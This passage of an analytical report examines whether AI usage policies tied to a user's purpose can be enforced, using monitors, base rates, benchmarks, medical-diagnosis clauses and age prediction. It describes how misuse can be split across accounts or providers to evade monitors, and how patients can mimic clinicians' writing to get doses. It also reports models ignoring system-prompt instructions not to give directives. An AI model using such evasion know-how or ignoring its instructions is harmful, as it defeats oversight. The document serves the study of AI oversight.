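In practice, requests from the same sender are rarely independent. A novelist working on a hospital chapter might send ten medical questions in an afternoon. After the first, the other nine are unsurprising whether the sender is a novelist or a patient, so they add little evidence. A monitor that doubled the odds of the sender being a patient after each question would overestimate them.

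Repeated flags cause the same problem. A flag from the monitor with the 80% and 5% rates has a likelihood ratio of 16, so three independent flags would raise the probability to about 80%. But if the novelist's style triggered the first false alarm, it will probably trigger the next two.

Dependence between requests can also help a monitor, because requests that are ordinary individually may form an unusual pattern together. Tamkin and colleagues found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policy, and an honest marketer could have sent any of the requests. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. The deciding evidence was the relationship between accounts, which a monitor reading one conversation at a time could not have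 used. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that someone can spread a harmful project over innocuous requests to several companies' models, so that no single company has the whole pattern in its logs.

### Testing models on stated intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) presents one of several benchmarks that test how AI models respond as a user's intention changes. It has 115 sets of matched prompts, each containing a benign, a malicious and a *dual-use* version of the same task. A dual-use request makes sense for either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Each set also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use version, bringing the total to 805 prompts.

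The researchers tested 20 models and scored each response for utility. An unsafe response scored 0, and a safe one scored between 0 and 1 depending on how helpful it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. The malicious prompts account for part of the shortfall, because a model can often do little to help with them safely. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48.

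The way in which a model limited its help made a large difference:

| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A general answer on the requested topic | 22% | 58% |
| A concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 54% | 19% |
| A direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Refusals made up the small remainder. General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, which Uppaal and colleagues attribute to the fact that a general answer can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. That is plausible, but the models may have given general answers mainly to the riskier prompts, which would make general answers look worse than they are. The same selection problem affects the lower unsafe rate for reframed answers, though the gap there is much wider.

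Automatic grading adds some uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses and was also one of the models tested, while GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and also ranked first. In a check on dual-use responses, the grader's harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the human scores by an average of 0.78, compared with 0.56 between one human and the rest. The broad differences in the table are therefore more reliable than the small gaps between models.

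Small changes in wording changed whether the models responded safely in 25% of the dual-use sets, although the paraphrases in each set had the same meaning and were equally ambiguous. The models gave safe responses to every paraphrase in 53% of the sets and unsafe responses to every paraphrase in 21%.

Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognized the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe details when answering the same prompts. Better recognition of risky requests would therefore fix only some of the failures.

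The purpose is written into each benign or malicious prompt, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can detect a hidden purpose. From the text alone, the human annotators accepted every benign prompt as benign and every malicious one as malicious, which means the total variation distance between the two groups of texts is close to its maximum. If a person with a malicious aim sent the benign version, the model would treat it as benign, and the benchmark would count a full answer as a success.

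### When people do not hide their purpose

Most people have no reason to disguise what they want from a chatbot. A patient worried about her arm will usually write "my arm", and a student will often paste in the whole exam question, including the answer options. If permitted and forbidden purposes usually leave such clues, the texts differ enough for a classifier to guess most purposes correctly. Companies already rely on such guesses to study how people use their products.

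In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analyzed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A language model labelled each message as work-related or not, based on the message and part of the conversation before it. The researchers did not read the messages themselves. The share labelled unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

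According to Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*, the instructions for the work classifier give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not part of work. That is a sensible guess, but a beautician might ask the question for a client. One such error makes almost no difference to an estimate for millions of messages, but it would matter a good deal to the beautician if the company used the same label to enforce a rule against professional use.

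Researchers usually check such classifiers by comparing them with human labellers. They often report the agreement as *kappa*, which is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The correction for chance matters because two people who each label 73% of messages non-work would agree on about 61% of all messages even if they each picked the non-work ones at random.

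Thoughtful Technologist reports that OpenAI's researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The human labellers' agreement on conversation topics had a kappa of only 0.46, so the classifier had no clear human standard to match.

Agreement is higher when the categories are broad. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their chat histories. They used a classifier from Anthropic's research to sort the conversations into work, coursework and personal use. The classifier matched the human label on 88% of 194 test items (kappa 0.82). The researchers had left out ambiguous cases, though, which a monitor would have the most trouble with.

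*When Less Is More* (2026) reports almost the same kappa, 0.815, for a classifier that sorted 1,000 queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and personal. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.743 between the human consensus and a classifier that sorted conversations by domain of use.

Finer distinctions are harder to make. *Working with AI* (2025) matched users' goals to a standard list of work activities. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.58 for pairs of human annotators, and between 0.35 and 0.44 for the classifier paired with the same annotators. Many policy clauses need distinctions at least this fine. To apply Anthropic's censorship clause, for instance, a monitor must determine whether someone is sorting posts "on behalf of a government organization", and knowing that the task is work-related would not be enough.

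Even perfect agreement between a classifier and human labellers would not show that the labels are correct, because the labellers usually read the same text as the classifier. In *When Less Is More*, the annotators received exactly the same query text and job information as the classifier. In similar tests of Clio, reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was correlated at 0.84 with the reviewers' ratings.

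These results show that the classifiers label conversations much as people do. But if a patient and a novelist send the same question about a numb arm, two human labellers and a classifier could all label both messages "personal health" and be wrong about the novelist. High agreement is therefore possible even when the total variation distance is zero. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio "cannot definitively determine user intentions" and may miss misuse if someone's real intention differs from the one they present.

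A better test would compare the text with the sender's own account of their purpose. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) offers some evidence from programmers who stated an intention and then worked with a chatbot. In a control group with an ordinary chatbot, only 38% of conversations followed the stated intention in every prompt, and 36% departed from it in more than half of their prompts. Departures usually began with the second prompt.

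Nobody in that study had a purpose to hide. The programmers may have expressed themselves badly or changed their minds after seeing the first answer. In that second case, a classifier could still have identified their new intention correctly, so the figures do not measure the classifier's error rate. They show that a purpose someone declares at the start can be a poor guide to the rest of the conversation.

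The argument that most people are open about their purpose still holds for some rules. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to search conversations about US politics and voting for risks it had not anticipated. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its policy banned, such as writing campaign material. A request for a leaflet that praises a candidate gives a monitor good evidence of the leaflet's purpose.

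Openness among users in general is much weaker evidence about people with rare and harmful purposes, who have the most reason to disguise them. If 1 sender in 1,000 has the forbidden purpose, a classifier that labels everyone as permitted is right 99.9% of the time and detects nobody. A developer needs to know the detection rate among people trying to avoid detection, but a random sample of conversations contains few of them. Enforcement may also make ordinary users less open. If a chatbot refuses to discuss "my arm" but answers questions about "a 54-year-old woman", patients have a reason to write in the third person.

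### Limiting the answer

A developer can also avoid judging purpose by deciding what a model may write, whoever is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this approach that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The company had previously trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. Whether a model answered depended heavily on wording. In one example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks equipment but refused a blunter request for the same information.

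Under the new method, the main question is whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. A model can answer a harmless request in full. If a detailed answer would be dangerous, the model can offer general information instead, and if even that would break the rules, it should decline and suggest a safe alternative. For example, it may give a broad overview of commonly known car theft methods, but not instructions.

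OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages. The model first learns from example answers that follow the written safety policy. It then practises on more prompts, and automatic graders give each response a reward:

r = h × s

Here h and s are scores for helpfulness and safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with useful alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the overview. A minor violation lowers s without reducing it to 0, so the penalty grows with the seriousness of the violation.

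Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four responses from each model to each prompt. In a controlled experiment, they compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways as well.

In the controlled experiment, the new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness, measured on a four-point scale and only for safe responses, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

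Human reviewers then compared pairs of responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all on topics related to illegal behaviour. They used their own judgment of safety and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Released: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released: GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

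The unsafe responses that remained were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled experiment is better evidence that the training itself helped, because a newer model might be safer for other reasons. In that experiment, the training mainly made the model more helpful while keeping it about as safe.

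A model assigned the labels "benign", "dual-use" and "malicious" from the prompt alone, so the results for those categories have the same limitation as OpenSafeIntent. That limitation matters less for safe-completions, which do not depend on identifying a hidden purpose. Someone who disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one should receive the same limited answer as everyone else who sends that text. A stated purpose still counts, because a model should refuse anyone who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

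The OpenSafeIntent results suggest that leaving out details may not be enough to make a limited answer safe. GPT-5.4 had the best utility score in that benchmark, but it still gave unsafe details in response to some requests it could recognize as risky. Answering a safer version of the request seems more promising than answering the original vaguely.

Vague answers can also please users without making anyone safer. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 participants to imagine having either the benign or the malicious motive and rate responses to the neutral queries. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The assigned motive had almost no effect on ratings, and participants liked full answers best even when the motive was malicious. The study measured how people felt about the answers, so it can't show whether the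 general answers were safe. Its partial answers were also deliberately vague and didn't tell users that anything was missing, whereas OpenAI's method rewards models for openly explaining why they declined.

If a company limits the answer, a professional with a legitimate need for the dangerous details receives the same overview as everyone else, unless an identity check allows the company to treat that person differently. The method also works only when the answer itself contains dangerous details. A list of posts that criticize a ministry contains no dangerous instructions, so the company has nothing it could remove to stop a censor from using the list while keeping it useful to a historian.

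### One answer for everyone who might be asking

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a more general rule for requests from people Claude can't identify. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in that context and choose the response that is best across the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the help to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm or because the benefit to the rest is large.

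The constitution gives no formula, but a simple calculation captures the main idea. Let π be the probability that the sender has a harmful purpose, given everything in the log. Let B be the benefit of helping an honest sender, and let H be the harm if a malicious sender receives the same help. Helping is better than refusing if

(1 − π) × B > π × H.

If 1 sender in 1,000 is malicious, helping is better as long as the harm from one misuse is less than 999 times the benefit of one honest use. Anthropic's example of a question about child predators' tactics would probably pass this test, because many worried parents could benefit from knowing the warning signs and a predator would learn little from them. Claude can also answer in part, describing the warning signs and leaving out anything that would mainly help an offender.

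A monitor can still contribute to this decision even if nearly all of its flags are wrong. The monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags about 62 honest senders for each malicious one it catches, and leaves about 4,745 unflagged for each malicious one it misses. Its flags change the best decision only if a misuse would do between about 62 and 4,745 times as much harm as an honest use does good. Below that range the model should help both groups, and above it the model should help neither. At a ratio of 500, for example, the model should help people who aren't flagged and refuse or limit its answer to people who are, although more than 98% of the flagged people are honest.

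The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well. A developer can estimate how often people send a message but may have little idea how many senders have a harmful purpose, particularly if those senders hide it. The mix of senders can also change with the response. If a model becomes known for answering a question, people whom other models have refused may start taking the question to it, and the old estimate of π will be too low. Comparing harms with benefits is harder still, since it may require weighing a small chance of violence against the convenience of thousands of students.

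The rule can also make an honest person lose access because of what a few others would do, since everyone who sends the same text in the same context receives the same treatment. For the request to sort posts about a ministry, Claude would have to weigh the harm that a few censors could do against the value to historians and journalists. If Claude helped, a censor who used the list would still have broken Anthropic's usage policy, even though Claude had followed the constitution correctly.

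## Medical diagnosis as a test case

Whether someone has broken a "not for medical diagnosis" restriction depends on several facts, and only some of them appear in a log.

### What the text shows

A monitor can usually detect whether a message describes a particular person's symptoms, names a condition or asks for a dose. It can also detect whether the answer explains a symptom in general ("sudden numbness on one side can be a sign of a stroke") or applies medical knowledge to the person described ("your numbness may be a stroke").

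The text doesn't show whether the person described exists, whether anyone will rely on the answer, or whether a clinician will check it first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) needed data from outside the conversations to measure reliance in *Directional AI Advice*. They ran a trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, offered a random group of patients a chatbot before their appointments, and linked the chat logs to hospital records.

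Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits with diagnostic testing by 2.7 points, from 23%. Both changes matched the advice of the chatbot, which attached cautions to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. So some patients acted on what they read, which the chat logs alone would not have shown. Even the linked records show it only as an average across patients.

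### The medical clauses

Anthropic's usage policy allows medical diagnosis with conditions. It classes diagnosis as a "high-risk" recommendation, along with changing a treatment or dose and "interpreting an individual's symptoms or test results" to reach a diagnosis. A qualified person must review such a recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and whoever delivers it must disclose that AI helped produce it.

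These conditions suit a clinic better than the woman with the numb arm. The policy applies them to "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation. Read literally, it would require a clinician to check Claude's answer before the woman saw it, and require her to tell herself that AI was involved. The second requirement would be pointless, so the clause is probably meant for people who pass recommendations on to others. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* discussed the requirements under the heading "high-risk consumer-facing use cases". The current requirements don't use that phrase, so the literal reading remains possible.

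The policy also exempts several activities, and they differ in how much a monitor can check:

- **General information.** Claude may explain how a condition or treatment works "without applying it to the individual's circumstances". A monitor can largely read this off the answer, although there are borderline cases. A list of common causes of arm numbness in women in their fifties is nearly a textbook passage, but it also fits one woman rather well.
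- **A diagnosis already given.** Claude may help someone understand what a qualified person has told them. The monitor has only the user's word that this happened. It can see when the user goes further, for instance by asking whether to double a dose.
- **Internal drafting.** A summary that suggests a diagnosis is exempt as long as it is not the recommendation that someone finally delivers. A clinic could keep the summary as a working note or paste it into a message to the patient, and the log would be the same.

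OpenAI's rule on tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" depends on similar facts. A monitor can usually detect whether advice is tailored, but whether it requires a licence depends on local law, and the "appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional happens outside the conversation. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes for high-stakes uses only as clarifications and does not specifically address this rule.

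The same clause also bars customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, a restriction that is much easier to check. California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, is similar. Chen and colleagues describe it as forbidding developers and deployers from using wording or design elements that imply care from a licensed professional. A monitor can search system prompts and outputs for such claims, and would probably find many. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,055 customized health chatbots available in September 2024, in which 59% posed as medical experts. Removing the word "Doctor" from a chatbot's name would satisfy this part of the rule, but people could still use it for diagnosis.

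### Six exchanges

The six invented exchanges below show how well a monitor could apply Anthropic's medical clause if it saw only the prompt and the answer. The clause is read literally here, so it also covers people asking about themselves. A case is *decidable* if the text determines the verdict, *inferable* if the text only makes one verdict much more likely, and *undecidable* if it does neither.

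| Exchange | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "How does a stroke differ from a migraine?" The model explains both. | Decidable: permitted | The answer applies to nobody in particular |
| A question about a man with chest pain, with options A to D. The model chooses B and explains why. | Inferable: probably permitted | Mostly students send these, but a patient could disguise his own symptoms as an exam question |
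| "My cardiologist says this tracing shows atrial fibrillation. Can you show me where?" The model points out the irregular beats. | Inferable: probably permitted | Few people have a reason to invent the cardiologist |
| "What could make a 54-year-old woman's left arm suddenly go numb?" The model ranks the likely causes for her. | Undecidable | A patient, a student and a novelist could all send this |
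| "Male, 61, creatinine 190, on lisinopril. Draft an assessment and plan." The model drafts both. | Undecidable | A doctor may check the draft, or a website may send it straight to the patient |
| "Here are my blood results. What's wrong with me?" The model says she probably has an iron deficiency. | Inferable: probably a breach | Most people who upload results and write "my" are asking about themselves |

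A monitor can tell whether the first exchange is allowed only because Anthropic's exemption depends on what the answer contains. A patient could ask how strokes differ from migraines because she wants to work out which she is having. A rule against using the model for the *purpose* of diagnosis would prohibit her question, but under Anthropic's wording she can still get the general explanation.

If chatbots began refusing to read heart tracings unless a doctor had already read them, users would have a reason to claim falsely that a cardiologist had read theirs, and the third classification would become less certain.

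The blood test is the monitor's strongest evidence of a breach, but it is not proof, because a nursing tutor might upload a practice report and write as the patient to see how the chatbot responds. The product the woman is using also matters. An ordinary consumer app would show her the answer immediately, whereas a clinic could hold the same answer until a nurse approved it. Under OpenAI's licence rule, her own question would not be a breach, but the company behind the app would need to have involved a licensed professional.

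### Telling a model not to diagnose

A deployer might try to avoid these uncertainties by instructing the model not to give diagnoses to anyone. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested instructions of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They took the instructions from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on when software counts as a medical device. Software that supports a clinician's decision can be exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, it offers recommendations the clinician can review independently, but it counts as a device if it issues a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment.

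The researchers told each model that it was a support tool in a physician's office, that the FDA had not authorized it as a device, and that it must therefore not give specific directives, especially in an emergency. They then asked for advice on preventive care, followed by one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, then repeated the whole test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

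| Request | GPT-4: device-like | Llama-3: device-like |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The preventive-care figures count only final responses. In four cases, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice, then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, the examples made no difference to the overall rates. The rates for the intern's plea did change, but each percentage is based on only 25 responses, and the models may also have changed. An earlier preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), reports only the basic instructions and only the May 2024 versions, so the researchers probably tested the examples on the October versions.

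The models broke their instructions by giving device-like advice, but much of it was what a bystander should hear, such as to give naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems too generous, since their table lists Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

Both models are now old. The largest recent study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), instead tested what 41 models recommended by default, with no system prompt. It presented 19 mental health cases in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. Five questions per case and three runs of each produced 35,055 responses.

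The models' answers varied considerably with the writer's apparent role. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When the prompt asked only what the model would recommend, the models suggested the drug in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When the prompt asked about medication directly, the rates were much closer, at 91%, 83% and 79%. The models also gave clinicians a dose more often, in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug, compared with 4 of 265 for everyone else.

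It is unclear how much of this difference comes from role alone. The clinician's version also named the diagnosis and used the clipped style of a medical chart, while the patient's version had misspellings and missing apostrophes. Any of these differences could have affected how technical the answer was. The uncertainty hardly matters for enforcement, because a patient can copy everything in the clinician's version. If no one checks professional credentials, a model that gives doses only to people who write like doctors will also give them to patients who imitate that style.

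### How often models add disclaimers

Developers also rely on disclaimers, in which the model says it isn't a doctor or can't give medical advice. Unlike the user's purpose, a disclaimer is in the text, so a monitor can check for it. Researchers who have checked report very different disclaimer rates.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted explicit statements about the model's own limits as disclaimers, but not advice to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Disclaimers appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety, where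 a mistake could be most dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the other three 2025 models were at or near zero. Averaging the four gives about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one.

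Two studies from 2026 found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers that involved images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested models on children's hip X-rays, the rates ranged from 60.0% for Claude to 96.9% for GPT-4o. That study defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did, but Sharma's team had found GPT-4o's rates on other medical images close to zero by late 2024. Disclaimer rates evidently depend heavily on the kind of image and the wording of the question, so no single percentage describes how often AI models add disclaimers.

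Flathers and colleagues counted disclaimers and referrals separately. They found that 11% of responses included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to advise, while 85% recommended consulting a professional. The disclaimer rate was below 2% for 21 of the 41 models and 91% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. Claude Fable 5 referred patients to a professional in 99% of responses but included a disclaimer in only 2%. The referral figures are less certain because another model did the counting. In a sample that people also checked, the model counted referrals in 85% of responses, while the people counted them in 74%.

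A referral is probably more useful to a patient than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor, which she already knows. But a monitor can't determine from either one what she will do with the rest of the answer. The chatbot can name a likely condition, recommend a drug and then tell her to see a doctor, and she may or may not go.

### Whose intention the law examines

Medical device law also depends on purpose, but the relevant purpose is the manufacturer's. In the United States, a product is a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis" or treatment of disease, among other things. Regulators infer that intention from what the manufacturer has said and done, so they don't need to know why a particular person typed a question.

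According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA may consider evidence beyond advertising, including how a product is designed, the circumstances in which it is distributed, and what the company knows about how customers actually use it.

The intended audience also matters, because US law excludes some decision support software from device regulation only if it is for health professionals. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has previously treated software for patients and caregivers as a device. The exclusion also requires that the professional be able to review the basis for each recommendation. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models do not meet this condition, because an explanation that a model writes afterwards is not the reasoning that produced its answer, and a real citation may not support the claim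 attached to it.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software and on general wellness products on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as promoting AI innovation, although neither document specifically mentions AI. The agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that many existing policies remain and the change is not fundamental. The eased enforcement concerns software for clinicians, so it offers little obvious help to a company whose chatbot answers patients.

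European law gives more weight to documents. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise starts from the manufacturer's declared purpose, which regulators then assess. Marsfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if the manufacturer sells it for holding down a patient's tongue.

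Researchers applied these rules to a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. They assessed different designs, and four legal scholars reviewed the results over three rounds until everyone agreed. The analysis is not official guidance, but it shows that small design decisions can greatly affect how a chatbot is regulated. A chatbot that answers "What are common symptoms of a stroke?" provides health education and usually falls outside the device rules. One designed to answer "Are my current symptoms a sign of a stroke?" does the work of a clinician. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, which automatically makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

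The distinction resembles Anthropic's line between general information and advice applied to an individual, except that regulators apply it to the product as a whole. On Marsfeldt and colleagues' reading, an occasional diagnostic answer doesn't change a chatbot's legal status. But repeated departures from the stated purpose may show that the manufacturer has described the product wrongly, and regulators may then reassess it.

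### When the logs contradict the disclaimer

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records. The company says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. People disagree about whether the disclaimer is tenable given such heavy use.

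The case for the disclaimer is that a general-purpose tool doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it medical questions. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that applications can fall outside device regulation if their makers did not design them for medical purposes or to replace clinical judgment. People have long used textbooks and search engines to diagnose themselves. Users also bear some responsibility. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, said people have to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

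The Petrie-Flom Center article argues the opposite. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, and it markets the health version as a way to understand test results. If the product has no safeguards against diagnostic use, the article says, leaving them out is a deliberate design choice and therefore evidence of intended use.

That last step is too broad, because it would also imply that a search engine is intended for diagnosis if it doesn't block questions about symptoms. The argument from marketing is stronger, because a company that invites people to upload their medical records and promises to help them understand their results has done more than allow medical questions. The 230 million figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since discussing health includes asking about sleep, exercise or a diagnosis that a doctor has already given.

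The company's logs could supply a better figure. Regulators assessing a product need only the overall share of messages that ask for a diagnosis, which a classifier with known error rates could estimate. But if knowing about medical use counts against a company, the company has a reason not to measure it.

Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could make the disclaimer matter less by creating an authorization for "generalized" decision support, which would not tie a model to one medical use. A developer could then seek approval for the medical questions its model actually receives, instead of declaring that it isn't meant to answer them. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman said this would probably be easier than confining a language model to a single approved use, but that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety and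 effectiveness across such a broad range of uses.

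## Who the user is and what they are authorised to do

Some restrictions depend on facts about the user, such as whether she is over 18, holds a medical licence or has permission to test a company's network. Age, native language and expertise affect how people write, what they ask about and when they are online, so a monitor can estimate them with some error. A licence or permission is a legal status that someone else grants and can take away. If a medical board suspends a doctor's licence, her messages will look the same as they did before.

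Traits and statuses often go together. Someone who writes like a cardiologist probably is one, and most cardiologists have licences. But a monitor that judges by writing style will misclassify exceptions such as suspended doctors, and those are the people for whom a licensing rule matters most.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

Age is the best-measured trait, because OpenAI estimates it for ChatGPT accounts and outsiders have tested the results. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active during the day, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. Most of these signals come from the account's history, so a monitor that reads a single conversation would not have them.

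The age prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that, since August 2026, accounts go automatically into a restricted version of the product if the system estimates that the user is under 18 or the user says they are between 13 and 17. The account stays active, but the teen version limits graphic violence, romantic role play and content about extreme dieting, among other things.

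In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI committed to defaulting to the under-18 experience when its system is unsure of someone's age. It had not yet released the system. The default should reduce the number of minors who get the adult version, but it should also restrict more adults.

An adult whom the system has misclassified as a minor can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. A selfie alone is a weaker check than an ID because it provides only another estimate of the person's age, not a date of birth.

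Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. If an adult verifies and then lets a 14-year-old use the account, the system that might have detected the child is no longer running.

### How often it is wrong

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults and that about 100 million users a week were under 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Together, these figures imply that up to 12 million minors a week would get the adult version. The real number could be lower, because teenagers who give their true age need no prediction and it is unclear whether the 12% includes them.

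The error rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats. Early that month it postponed the launch indefinitely. The company said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the decision.

With a 12% miss rate, the system detects 88% of minors, but that figure doesn't measure how many adults it restricts by mistake. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If about 100 million of them are minors, each percentage point in the false alarm rate means about 9 million adults are wrongly restricted. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, the system would wrongly restrict 45 million adults and correctly restrict 88 million minors, so about one in three restricted users would be an adult. False alarms would make up a far larger share of detections for rare harmful purposes, because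 users with such purposes are much less common than minors.

The evidence on real adults is anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, whom ChatGPT had placed in its teen version. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on topics that interest teenagers may have triggered the mistakes. One user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The appeal process corrects errors only for people willing to use it, so the adults who value their privacy most are likely to stay misclassified.

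The most recent outside test found the opposite error. It is reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as locker combinations, middle-school homework and starting puberty. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

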